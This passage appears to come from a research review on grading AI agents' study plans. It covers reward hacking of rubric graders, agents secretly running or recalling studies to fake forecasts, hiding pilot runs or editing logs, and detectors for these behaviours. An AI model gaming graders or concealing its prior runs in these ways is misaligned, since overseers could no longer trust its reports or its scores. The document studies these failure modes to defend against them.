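The gap reflects more than feasibility, because the reviewers' final scores often depended heavily on how well the method had performed. A missing baseline or an unaffordable evaluation is a fault in the plan. But if a proper test shows that a method doesn't work, the plan may still have been good, and lowering its score would bring back the reward for positive findings. Selection effects, which a later section covers, may also account for some of the gap.

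A more recent comparison supports the point that text alone is a poor basis for judging an idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) collected 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and giving it access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been improvements, but the researchers had revised their own versions in response to real results, and the text did not show the judge what they had learned.

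### When the grader is also an AI

In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had reviewers score the feasibility of research plans that nobody carried out. Each of eight physics projects had four one-page plans with the same title, background and goal, one from a researcher and one from each of three mid-2025 AI assistants. Four senior physicists and two newer models scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 with authorship hidden. Their average scores for feasibility, which included the timeline and awareness of risks, were as follows.

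| Reviewer | AI plans | Human plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.96 | 3.38 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.80 | 3.13 |

The physicists rated feasibility as the weakest aspect of the AI plans, but they rated the human plans only 0.07 higher. With eight projects and four reviewers who often disagreed, that difference is not meaningful. The study therefore offers no evidence that AI plans are less feasible than human ones, but it suggests that a model used as a grader may rate AI plans as more feasible than people do.

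The models also had to guess who had written each plan, and they got all 32 right. Among the signs of AI authorship, their explanations included exhaustive lists of tools, timelines in round numbers of months and boilerplate steps for reducing risk. The rubric awarded high marks for specifying tools and addressing risks, so this stock material could also have raised the AI plans' scores.

### An itemised budget

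An agent can't satisfy a grader as easily with stock text if the grader asks for quantities, such as those in an itemised budget. The budget lists everything the study will use, including people's time, computing, data and equipment. For each item, it gives the number of units, the unit cost and the source of both figures.

Suppose an agent proposes that native speakers should rate 500 outputs in each of five languages, with three raters per output and two minutes per rating. The time required is:

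500 × 5 × 3 × 2 minutes = 15,000 minutes = 250 hours

Rating the outputs of one method takes 250 hours, nearly two and a half times as long as the average participant in the study by Si and colleagues spent on an entire project. At $20 an hour, the ratings cost $5,000. If the same three people rate all the outputs in a language, the work takes 15 raters, each working for almost 17 hours. Comparing the outputs of a new method with those of an existing one takes 500 hours of rating.

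The sample size in the budget must match the one in the power calculation. Otherwise an agent could claim 80% power from 500 outputs per language but budget for 100, which would take only 50 hours. With a fifth of the sample, the standard error is about 2.2 times as large, and the power drops to about 24%.

An agent can do the same with repeated training runs. In the example from the section on power, a study needed 17 runs of each of two methods. If a run takes eight hours on one graphics processor, the study needs 272 processor-hours. An agent that budgets for only three runs of each method reduces this to 48, which also looks reasonable unless the grader checks it against the claimed power.

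### An independent cost estimate

An agent can still understate the unit costs, for instance by assuming that raters need 30 seconds instead of two minutes. Another person or model should therefore estimate the study's cost from the description of its methods, without seeing the agent's figures.

The grader that supplies the reward is a poor choice for checking feasibility, because training can exploit what it misses about cost, as seems to have happened in the experiment by Goel and colleagues. Records of finished projects are a better starting point. For a three-month study of prompting methods, for example, the 103 hours participants spent are more informative than any feasibility rating.

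The estimator will make mistakes too, so a plan shouldn't fail just because its budget is slightly below the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 250 hours and the agent budgeted 150. If the natural logarithm of the ratio between actual and estimated hours has averaged zero in past projects, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of finishing within 150 hours is about 15%. The grader can use that probability in the score.

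An agent could then raise its score by asking for a huge budget. Conix and colleagues describe similar behaviour among human applicants, who may request more than they need because of minimum grant sizes or pressure from their universities. The developer can prevent this by setting the budget for each research goal in advance, so that the agent has to design a study that fits it.

The developer can still use the agent's own estimates to check whether it systematically understates costs, by averaging the discrepancies over many plans, as with promised standard errors. Suppose that for honest agents, the logarithm of the ratio between the independent estimate and the agent's estimate averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the independent estimates for 25 plans are typically 1.5 times the agent's, the average log ratio is 3.4 standard errors above zero.

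### A dry run

Neither estimate will show that a dataset is no longer available or that the code crashes. To find such problems, the developer can have someone carry out a small part of the study. In the rating example, a dry run with 1% of the sample takes 15 people about two and a half hours of combined work to produce 75 ratings. If each rating takes three and a half minutes instead of two, the full study will need about 440 hours. The dry run also shows whether anyone can find three suitable raters for every language.

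The developer should choose the fraction at random, because an agent could pick the shortest outputs or the easiest language. Two dry runs of different sizes are better than one, since running time doesn't always grow in proportion to the sample. For example, a program that compares every item with every other might take one hour on 1% of the data and four hours on 2%. Multiplying the first figure by 100 gives 100 hours, but the full run would take about 10,000.

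A dry run also produces a few results, which must not influence the plan score, or the developer would be rewarding lucky findings from a tiny sample. The agent also shouldn't see these results before its plan is final, because it could use them as a pilot study to choose its hypothesis. The person running it can tell the agent the time, the cost and any errors, but withhold the results.

A dry run can fail because of a wrong file name, which takes a minute to fix and reveals little about the design, or because of a missing dataset, which may make the study impossible. The developer can allow a fixed amount of time for repairs and fail only the plans that still don't work. Rejecting every plan that fails its first dry run could push the agent towards simple ideas, as in the 2026 experiment by Si, Yang and colleagues.

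### A log of changes

Some problems with a design appear only when someone runs the full study. That person should record every departure from the plan and the reason for it. Si and colleagues required this of their participants. They allowed changes to experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not to the proposed method, and they reviewed each requested change.

The number of changes is a poor measure of how realistic a plan was. The human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and the AI ideas 3.1. The two groups differed more in the kinds of change. Participants changed the evaluation metrics 13 times in the 24 AI projects and five times in the 19 human ones, and they dropped human evaluation only from AI projects.

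The grader can measure how much a change matters by applying the rubric again to the study as the researchers carried it out. If a plan scored 0.8 by meeting eight of ten criteria, but two of those eight depended on native speakers who never took part, the revised score is 0.6. An agent that receives the revised score gains nothing by promising an evaluation that nobody can afford. The revised score must depend only on what the researchers did, not on what they found.

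This is fair only if the plan made the change necessary. A participant may drop an evaluation because it is tedious, even though it fits the budget, so the log has to record what the budget allowed. If the agent carries out its own plan, it could leave embarrassing changes out of the log, so someone else should compile the log by comparing the plan with the code and the data.

An agent could also avoid changes by writing a vague plan. A plan to "evaluate the outputs with suitable raters" never needs changing, because it commits the agent to almost nothing. The log should therefore include every detail that the person carrying out the study had to supply. The AI ideas may have been better than the human ones in this respect, since participants had to change or fill in details of the prompts 7 times in the 24 AI projects, compared with 13 times in the 19 human ones.

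In the most extreme case, an idea was so vague that the participant had to invent much of the method. Si and colleagues stopped that project and excluded it, which made sense because they wanted to compare ideas as written. A developer checking feasibility should count such a plan as a failure, because excluding the least workable plans makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

### Studies that need groundwork

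A study is more likely to pass all these checks if its data and methods already exist. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to know how AI news systems serve speakers of a small language. There is no dataset and no accepted measure of success, so preparing the research might take a year. A rival who proposes to study a popular English-language system already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible. But if panels always decide this way, the lack of earlier research on the small language will keep it poorly studied.

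A developer can avoid some of this bias by letting an agent submit the groundwork as a separate plan. For the small language, the agent might propose only to collect 500 news recommendations and check whether three native speakers agree on their quality. At two minutes per rating, this would take 50 hours of the speakers' time and give whoever plans the larger study real figures for the budget.

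## Checking that the study has not already been run

A plan will pass every feasibility check if its author has already carried it out, because the budget will be accurate, the data will exist, and nothing in the protocol will need changing. In *How to Crack Pre-registration*, Yamada (2018) coined the term PARKing for registering a finished study. The researcher may repeat the experiment until the result looks good, then write an introduction that fits it.

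Yamada argues that PARKing tempts people who would never invent data, because it departs only slightly from ordinary work. Someone who has run a survey and drafted the paper can register the introduction and methods, wait a while, and then submit the rest. If the journal asks for the raw data, the researcher can change the computer's clock and save the files again. Yamada concluded that journals and reviewers had no way to detect this. Reviewers who demand design changes offer some protection, since nobody can change the design of a finished study, but a researcher can look for a journal with lenient reviewers.

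A year later, in *Questionable research practices following pre-registration* (2019), Ikeda, Xu and colleagues, including Yamada, demonstrated how they could use eight questionable practices to get statistical support for an ad hoc hypothesis despite preregistration. In the glossary entry *PARKing*, Xiao traces the term to both papers and suggests that the practice may amount to scientific misconduct.

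### How often it happens

No survey seems to have asked researchers how often they preregister a study after they know its results. Spector, in *PARKing Is Another Questionable Research Practice*, suspects that this happens, given how widespread other questionable practices are, which is plausible but not a measurement.

The nearest evidence comes from clinical trials. Leading medical journals require investigators to register a trial before they enrol the first patient, but many register late. *Publication bias in trials registered in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials* reports that 52% of 1,970 registrations from 2007, 2009 and 2011 were late. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports 37%, though most of the late ones were late by no more than 30 days. Late registration isn't PARKing if the dates are public, and investigators who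 have just enrolled their first patients don't yet know the results. These figures show how common the opportunity for PARKing is, without measuring how many investigators take it.

Investigators' own statements about when they registered a trial can be wrong. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined trials that the journal's editors had flagged as possibly registered late. The submission form asked authors whether they had registered prospectively. Of the 72 authors who answered and had registered late, 60 said they had registered prospectively. Some may have misunderstood the question, and flagged trials are not typical. But the delays were often long, with a median of 193 days among the late-registered trials submitted between 2019 and 2021.

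Blanco and colleagues took each trial's start date from the manuscript because investigators sometimes change the date in the registry. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (Holst and Carlisle, 2024) measured how often this happens, using every earlier version of the records for 11,908 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 trials (2%), the investigators first entered a start date before the registration date and later replaced it with one that made the registration look prospective. In 158 of these, they changed the date after the trial had finished. Holst and Carlisle checked 113 resulting publications. None mentioned the change, and 12 explicitly claimed prospective registration. The researchers have no evidence of intent, and some of the changes may be honest corrections.

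There seems to be no known case of a Registered Report that was based on data its authors had secretly collected beforehand. This is weak reassurance, because if Yamada is right, a careful author would not get caught.

### What authors have to declare

Some reviewers of Registered Reports ask authors how much they already know. The *Guide for Reviewers* from PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews such studies independently of journals, sets out levels of prior knowledge.

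| Level | The authors' position |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove they have not had access |
| 4 | The data exist, and the authors certify that they have not had access |
| 3 | They have access but certify that they have not looked at the data |
| 2 | They have looked at some of the data, but not at the key variables |
| 1 | They have seen the key variables but have not run the planned analyses |
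| 0 | They know the outcome or the likely outcome |

The platform refuses studies at Level 0. At Levels 1 and 2 it usually requires safeguards, such as a stricter significance threshold or an analyst who doesn't know which group is which. If parts of a study are at different levels, the whole study gets the lowest, and the platform publishes that level beside the abstract. EBT's *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions* describes a similar rule at another journal, where authors declare in the cover letter to what extent they have seen or analysed the data.

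These declarations help honest authors who want to use existing data. They do little against PARKing, since only Level 5 requires proof. A researcher who has secretly finished a study can declare Level 6, which requires the fewest safeguards and carries the most credibility.

### What private attempts do to the evidence

Secret runs matter most when a researcher makes several and reports one. If a hypothesis is false, a single test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. The chance that at least one of k independent tests does so is:

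1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Private attempts | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |

With 14 attempts, a researcher with nothing to find is more likely than not to find something. (If the attempts are different analyses of the same data, they are not independent and the chance is lower.)

Readers will trust a result far too much if they wrongly believe it came from a single registered test. Suppose that one in five hypotheses in a field is true and that each test has 80% power. After a single test, a significant result means the hypothesis is 80% likely to be true. If the researcher was willing to run the experiment up to 14 times and register the first success, the likelihood is only 33%, because nearly every true hypothesis and about half the false ones will produce a success.

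A researcher who admits to the 14 attempts can correct for them by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036. But a study with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 45% power at 0.0036, so admitting the attempts makes the study less likely to detect a real effect.

Yamada describes a variant called overissuing, in which a researcher registers many nearly identical experiments and reports only the successful ones. Each registration is genuine, but running more experiments still raises the probability that at least one succeeds by chance.

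### When a secret run pays

An agent rewarded only for the text of its plan gains nothing from knowing the study's result. Running the study might reveal a bug or a bad assumption, but fixing those improves the plan, and the agent has no reason to hide how it found them.

This changes when a developer adds some of the checks from earlier sections.

| What earns reward | What a secret run makes possible |
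|---|---|
| Convincing pilot data | Running several pilots and presenting the best |
| Accurate predictions | Presenting a known result as a forecast |
| Feasibility | Quoting the exact cost and omitting the versions that failed |
| Agreement with the protocol | Writing the protocol to match what the agent did |

An agent can improve its forecasting score by running the study before it predicts the result. In the earlier example of an open question tested with 80% power, the chance of a significant result is 42.5%. Suppose the developer scores forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. An honest agent that forecasts 42.5% averages 0.24. An agent that has already run the study, and will later submit the same data, scores 0 every time. It would soon look like an exceptional forecaster, and a grader that gives weight to track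 records would start to rely on its judgement about which questions are worth asking.

Cost limits human researchers more than it would limit an agent. Yamada expected PARKing to be easiest for rich laboratories, because it means discarding data that don't fit. An agent that studies small neural networks and has free use of a computing cluster is in the same position as a rich laboratory, and its experiments may take minutes.

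### Answers that somebody has already published

An agent can also know how a study will turn out without running anything if the study, or one very like it, is in its training data or in papers it has looked up.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how often AI research proposals reuse published work without credit. They gave 13 experts 50 documents written by AI systems. They had generated 36 of these with the code from Si and colleagues' idea experiments, and the other 14 were examples showcased in earlier papers. They told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers.

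The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed the scores for 12 documents, or 24% of the 50. In one proposal, a "resonance graph" was what an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the other steps matched too. The experts who reviewed that proposal in the original study had missed the match, but nobody had told them to look for copying.

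Telling the experts to assume plagiarism may have made them too quick to find it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The study has no human proposals for comparison, so it can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. It also used models from 2024, which had not been trained to get high scores for their plans.

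A grader who doesn't notice that a proposed study has already been run gives the agent credit for an idea that isn't its own. The agent may also know the answer to a question that the grader considers open. Training can make this worse if the goals come from published papers, as in Goel and colleagues' recipe. An agent that remembers the paper can describe the study it reports and meet the hidden criteria without planning anything.

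A developer can test for this by comparing the agent's accuracy on goals from papers published before and after its training cutoff. Suppose the agent correctly predicts 80 of 100 results from the earlier papers and 60 of 100 from the later ones. The gap is 3.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The later questions might be harder, though, and testing a second model with a different cutoff can help settle that. If the second model's accuracy also drops, but at its own cutoff, both models are probably reproducing results from their training data.

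### Searching for earlier work

Automatic searches were poor at finding the sources. The system that generated the proposals included a novelty check, which discarded only about 1% of them. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked two models to detect the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
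|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the source, so the hard part was finding the source. GPT-4o's memory may have been better because it had written the copies. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 proposals the researchers tried on them. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test could not measure false alarms.

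Current models are much better at searching, so a developer should repeat the test with the model that will do the checking. The experts' success suggests telling the searcher that somebody has already done this study and asking it to find out who. The search should start from a plain description of the steps, because searching for terms can miss an old method that has been given a new name. Asking the agent for citations is not enough. When Gupta and Pruthi tried this informally, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers.

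Finding an earlier study shouldn't disqualify a plan, because repeating a study can be worthwhile. PCI Registered Reports accepts replications on the same terms as original research. But a plan is at fault if it presents a replication as new.

### Results left by another agent

Developers often run many agents on shared storage, so one agent can propose a study that another has already run. Neither a literature search nor a check on the proposing agent's activity will catch this. Suppose one agent tries 14 variations of a training method and saves the results in a shared folder. Another agent opens the folder, sees that the ninth variation did best, and proposes to test it. The second agent's record shows no earlier runs, even though its hypothesis was picked from 14 variations that had already been tested.

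The second agent may not be hiding anything, because it can't know about the other 13 results if the first agent saved only the best one. The developer therefore has to count attempts across the whole system and record which files an agent opened before it submitted its plan. Forbidding agents to read each other's work would also solve the problem, but they would then repeat that work.

### Records of computation

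A developer can know far more about what an agent has done than a journal can know about what a laboratory has done. If the agent can run code only on machines that the developer meters, the log records how much computing it used before it registered the plan. The study in the last section's example needed 272 processor-hours, so an agent that had used only five could not have completed it.

The agent could have completed a smaller study. With a quarter of the sample, a study has 29% power instead of 80%, so its result is poor evidence but still gives the agent a hint of what the full study would find. Logs are also less useful for studies that need few resources, which an agent can hide among its ordinary work, and they don't record anything it runs on machines outside the developer's control. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, or it could falsify them as Yamada's researcher falsifies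 the computer's clock.

### Releasing the data after registration

A stronger safeguard is to withhold the data for the real test until the plan is final. This is Level 5 in the table above, except that the developer enforces it instead of asking for proof. Chambers and Tzavella mention a similar option for existing datasets, in which researchers run the key analyses on a part of the data they have never seen.

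In machine learning, the developer can draw the random seeds after registration and withhold a set of test questions. Suppose an agent has privately tried a useless method 14 times and found one significant improvement. The agent could submit that false positive, but if it has to repeat the comparison with new seeds and new questions, the chance of a significant result is back to 5%. Changing only the seeds isn't enough if the agent chose its method by trying many on the same test questions, because the method may suit those questions by luck.

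Collecting new data keeps a secret run from tainting the evidence, but an agent can still use the run to improve its forecasts. In the forecasting example, an agent that ran the study privately would put the probability of a significant result at 76% after a private success and 18% after a private failure. Its average penalty on the new data would be 0.16, which is lower than the honest agent's 0.24 but higher than the 0 it would get by resubmitting its own data. A developer who rewards forecasts therefore needs the computation logs as well as new data.

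None of this works for data that are already public, because the agent may have seen them in training. The developer can only place the plan at a low level of the table and require a stricter threshold or a second dataset.

### Time-stamped commitments

Registration should leave a record that nobody can alter. The agent can send an independent server either the plan or a hash of it, which is a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone edits the text. The server stores what it receives with the time, which proves that the plan existed by then and that the agent hasn't changed it since.

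A time stamp doesn't prove that the study came later, so it has to be combined with control over the data. A record also helps only if somebody reads it. ClinicalTrials.gov had kept the original start dates of the trials that Holst and Carlisle studied, but comparing versions by hand was so laborious that the researchers wrote software to do it.

The developer should also require a result for every registered plan, or else an agent could register many plans and report on only some of them. PCI Registered Reports publishes a notice giving the reason when authors withdraw a study it has accepted. If an agent registers 14 plans and reports on one, the developer should list the other 13 beside the reported result.

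### Predictions that are too exact

An agent that resubmits old data may give itself away by predicting the results too well. Even someone who knows the true effect can't predict the random error in a particular sample.

In the earlier example of a teaching method, the standard error was about 1.8 points. A forecaster who knew that the true effect was 5 points would predict 5, and the study's estimate would fall within 0.1 points of that only about 4% of the time. The chance of coming that close in three such studies in a row is less than one in 10,000, so an agent that does so has either been very lucky or seen the data.

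Being right about the direction of an effect is much weaker evidence. Gupta and Pruthi cite a 2024 study in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than human experts did, so an agent that gets the direction right may just be a good forecaster. The test is also easy to evade, since the agent can round its prediction or shift it by a point. It will mainly catch agents that don't know about it, and developers who train agents against it will teach them to be vaguer.

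An agent that always follows its protocols should be checked for the same reason. Few of the EEG papers described in the first section fully followed their plans, so an agent that always does is either running very simple studies or writing the plans afterwards.

### Why pilot work should stay legal

Forbidding agents to run anything before they register would be the simplest rule, but it would make their plans worse. It would rule out the dry runs that reveal missing datasets and wrong cost estimates. It would also rule out preliminary studies, which PCI Registered Reports lets authors use to develop hypotheses, estimate effect sizes and show that their methods work. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* goes further and allows a series of unregistered experiments, with results, followed by a proposal for a registered one.

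Pilot work should be visible, and the main study shouldn't depend on it. Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to check that authors have clearly separated what they have done from what they have yet to do. PCI Registered Reports adds that the proposed study must be able to answer the question whatever the pilot showed. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, similarly argue that researchers should openly register their analyses of data that already exist, and offer a template.

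A developer can copy these rules by having the agent list every earlier run, including the failures, and checking the list against the computation logs. The agent should not lose points for declaring a run. If a plan is penalized because its pilot found no effect, or because the agent has already looked at some data, the agent will learn to leave the pilot out. The grader can give credit for what the pilot contributed to the design, such as a realistic standard deviation, and ignore whether the result was encouraging.

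The developer can be this generous if the main test uses new data. An agent that reports 14 pilots then doesn't need the stricter threshold of 0.0036, because none of those pilots counts towards the final result. It can test its hypothesis at 0.05 with the full 80% power, and hiding the pilots would not improve its chances.

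## Watching for score inflation during training

Training an agent on plan scores usually raises the scores, whether the plans are improving or the agent is learning to exploit the grader. A held-out grader can reveal the difference, as it did after step 120 in the experiment by Goel and colleagues. But a divergence between the two graders' average scores doesn't show which credit was undeserved or how the agent got it.

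Several experiments from 2026 give more detail, but they used answers to medical and scientific questions, instruction-following tasks and similar requests, not study plans. The examples below that involve plans are invented.

### Counting undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with one grader and checked its answers with a held-out panel of three stronger graders from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, all four graders applied the same rubrics to the model's answers to 300 test questions.

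A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met after marking it as not met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share, by rubric weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. The hypothetical example below uses one research goal and six equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
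|---|---|---|---|
| Names a primary outcome | Met | Met | 3 |
| Describes a suitable control group | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Gives evidence for the assumed effect | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Budgets for both recruitment and rating | Not met | Met | 0 |
| States the exclusion rules | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Allows for dropout | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The training grader's score rises from one of six criteria to five. The whole panel rejects two of the four newly credited criteria, so the exploitation rate is 50%. Credit for the exclusion rules doesn't count as undeserved because one panel member accepted them, which makes the rate a cautious estimate. If the criterion about the assumed effect had three times the weight of each of the others, the rate would be 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

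Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training graders. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% of each.

| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

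The strong grader wrongly credited only about 5% of all criteria, but the panel rejected a much larger share of its new credits, probably because criteria whose verdicts change are often borderline. The rejection rate is therefore unlikely to be near zero, and its trend matters more than its level.

The rate can also rise without any increase in exploitation. Suppose a careless grader gives 20 undeserved new credits in every 25 steps, while the number of genuine improvements falls from 30 to 10 as the agent runs out of things to learn. The rate rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of undeserved credits stays the same, so the developer should look at that number as well.

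In medicine, there is separate evidence that the answers got worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its improvement. Using a larger model as the agent didn't solve the problem. With the weak medical grader, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points whether the agent had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

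Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 undeserved credits by the mistake the grader had made.

| Grader's mistake | Share | What it could look like in a study plan |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a sample size and an allowance for dropout, and the plan gives only the sample size |
| Treating something unstated as if it were there | 34.6% | The plan mentions two groups, and the grader assumes random assignment |
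| Accepting something related to what the criterion asks for | 29.4% | The criterion asks for evidence for the assumed effect, and the plan explains why effect sizes matter |

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting criteria that have several parts should prevent many mistakes of the first kind. But it also creates another problem by giving the agent more separate points to collect.

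### A measure that needs no panel

Having three strong models check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the probabilities that the agent assigns to text. At each checkpoint, the agent writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The developer then calculates how likely the same agent would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

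gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the agent learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. For example, if the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.0 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2.

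In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training often correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's scores kept rising almost to the end, so someone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

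However, stopping at the right time made only a modest difference. Across the three sizes of medical model, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lowered the panel score by at most 0.13%, while choosing the one the training grader scored highest lowered it by between 0.45% and 1.81%. The measure also treats an answer written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

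### Judges who never see the rubric

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare whole answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong grader. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training made the answers nearly three times as long and raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A more accurate grader would not have prevented this, because the rubrics hardly penalised padding or errors. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that require it to avoid something made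 up 8.6%. Answers met 27.6% of the first kind before training and 42.5% after, while the share of the second kind they met fell slightly.

The two things happened together, but these figures don't show that one caused the other. The judges without the rubric also had a standard, since they were instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors.

The result also depends on the judge and the field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with two judges in four fields. The table shows the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

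| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges found that training had made the answers worse. In science they reached opposite conclusions, and a developer who consulted only one would have been confident in whichever conclusion it gave. A comparison without the rubric therefore needs several judges, and people should settle the cases where the judges disagree.

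A checklist of plan features is vulnerable in the same way. If a rubric asks for a control group, a power calculation, a budget and a list of risks, an agent can raise its score by adding material and loses nothing for adding too much. Before training, the developer can label each criterion by whether it rewards including something or leaving it out, then add up the weights for each type. Criteria such as "every experiment is needed to answer the question" need enough weight that unnecessary experiments lose more points than they earn.

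This weakness doesn't always make the overall result worse. In the study by Goel and colleagues, experts preferred the trained model's plans overall, perhaps because the training recipe limited plan length and applied guidelines that describe faults.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly how a grader is biased or when the agent begins to exploit that bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer by the rubric and another checks for a particular feature, which earns a bonus of 0.5. The agent is trained on the total, but the researchers can see the rubric score and the bonus separately.

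They planted four preferences, one at a time: for certain words, for friendly closing phrases, for a rigid three-part format and for self-praise. They tested each on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. The agent learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

Wang and colleagues tracked the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the planted feature. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step where both exceeded a threshold. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, used the most common onset and reported the full range.

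They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, to compare how common the feature was in good and poor answers. For example, if 60 of 100 good plans and 30 of 100 poor plans contain a section on risks, the odds ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or 3.5. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Onset according to the detector |
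|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Medicine | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

Within each task, the agent found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded had a higher odds ratio. This is probably because training makes good answers more common, along with the features that usually accompany them, so the agent produces those features often enough for the bonus to reinforce them. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training initially discouraged it. No ratio was far above 1, so the evidence mainly shows that agents are slow to find biases towards features of poor work. If the pattern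 continues above 1, agents will be quickest to find biases towards things good plans really do contain, such as statistical detail, and these are also the hardest to recognise as gaming.

Once discovered, a shortcut seems to spread more slowly if it is harder to produce. The three-part format spread most slowly, and the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

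The last column of the table comes from an AI agent that reads training logs. It sees the tasks, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, looks for a feature that has become more common, and counts it at intermediate steps to narrow down when the increase began. The better of its two versions found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the change was gradual. It cost about five cents per log to run.

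General-purpose coding agents also detected the hacking, but were less accurate about when it began. In the medical self-praise run, one agent's estimate was about 300 steps too early. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps missed the hacking in half the runs, even when it had access to the scores.

The detector had a complete log each time, so it identified when hacking began after training had ended, not while it was under way. All six logs contained hacking. Wang and colleagues left their two runs without hacking out of the evaluation, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A developer could still use such a detector to decide which checkpoint to keep, after testing it on logs from honest training.

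### Claims to have met the rubric

Some agents learn to claim in their answers that they have met the grader's criteria. *OPD Before RL* measured how much such claims can raise scores. The researchers trained a model to imitate answers by a larger model, which could see the rubrics and had instructions to maximise its score. They then trained the smaller model on rubric scores. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers.

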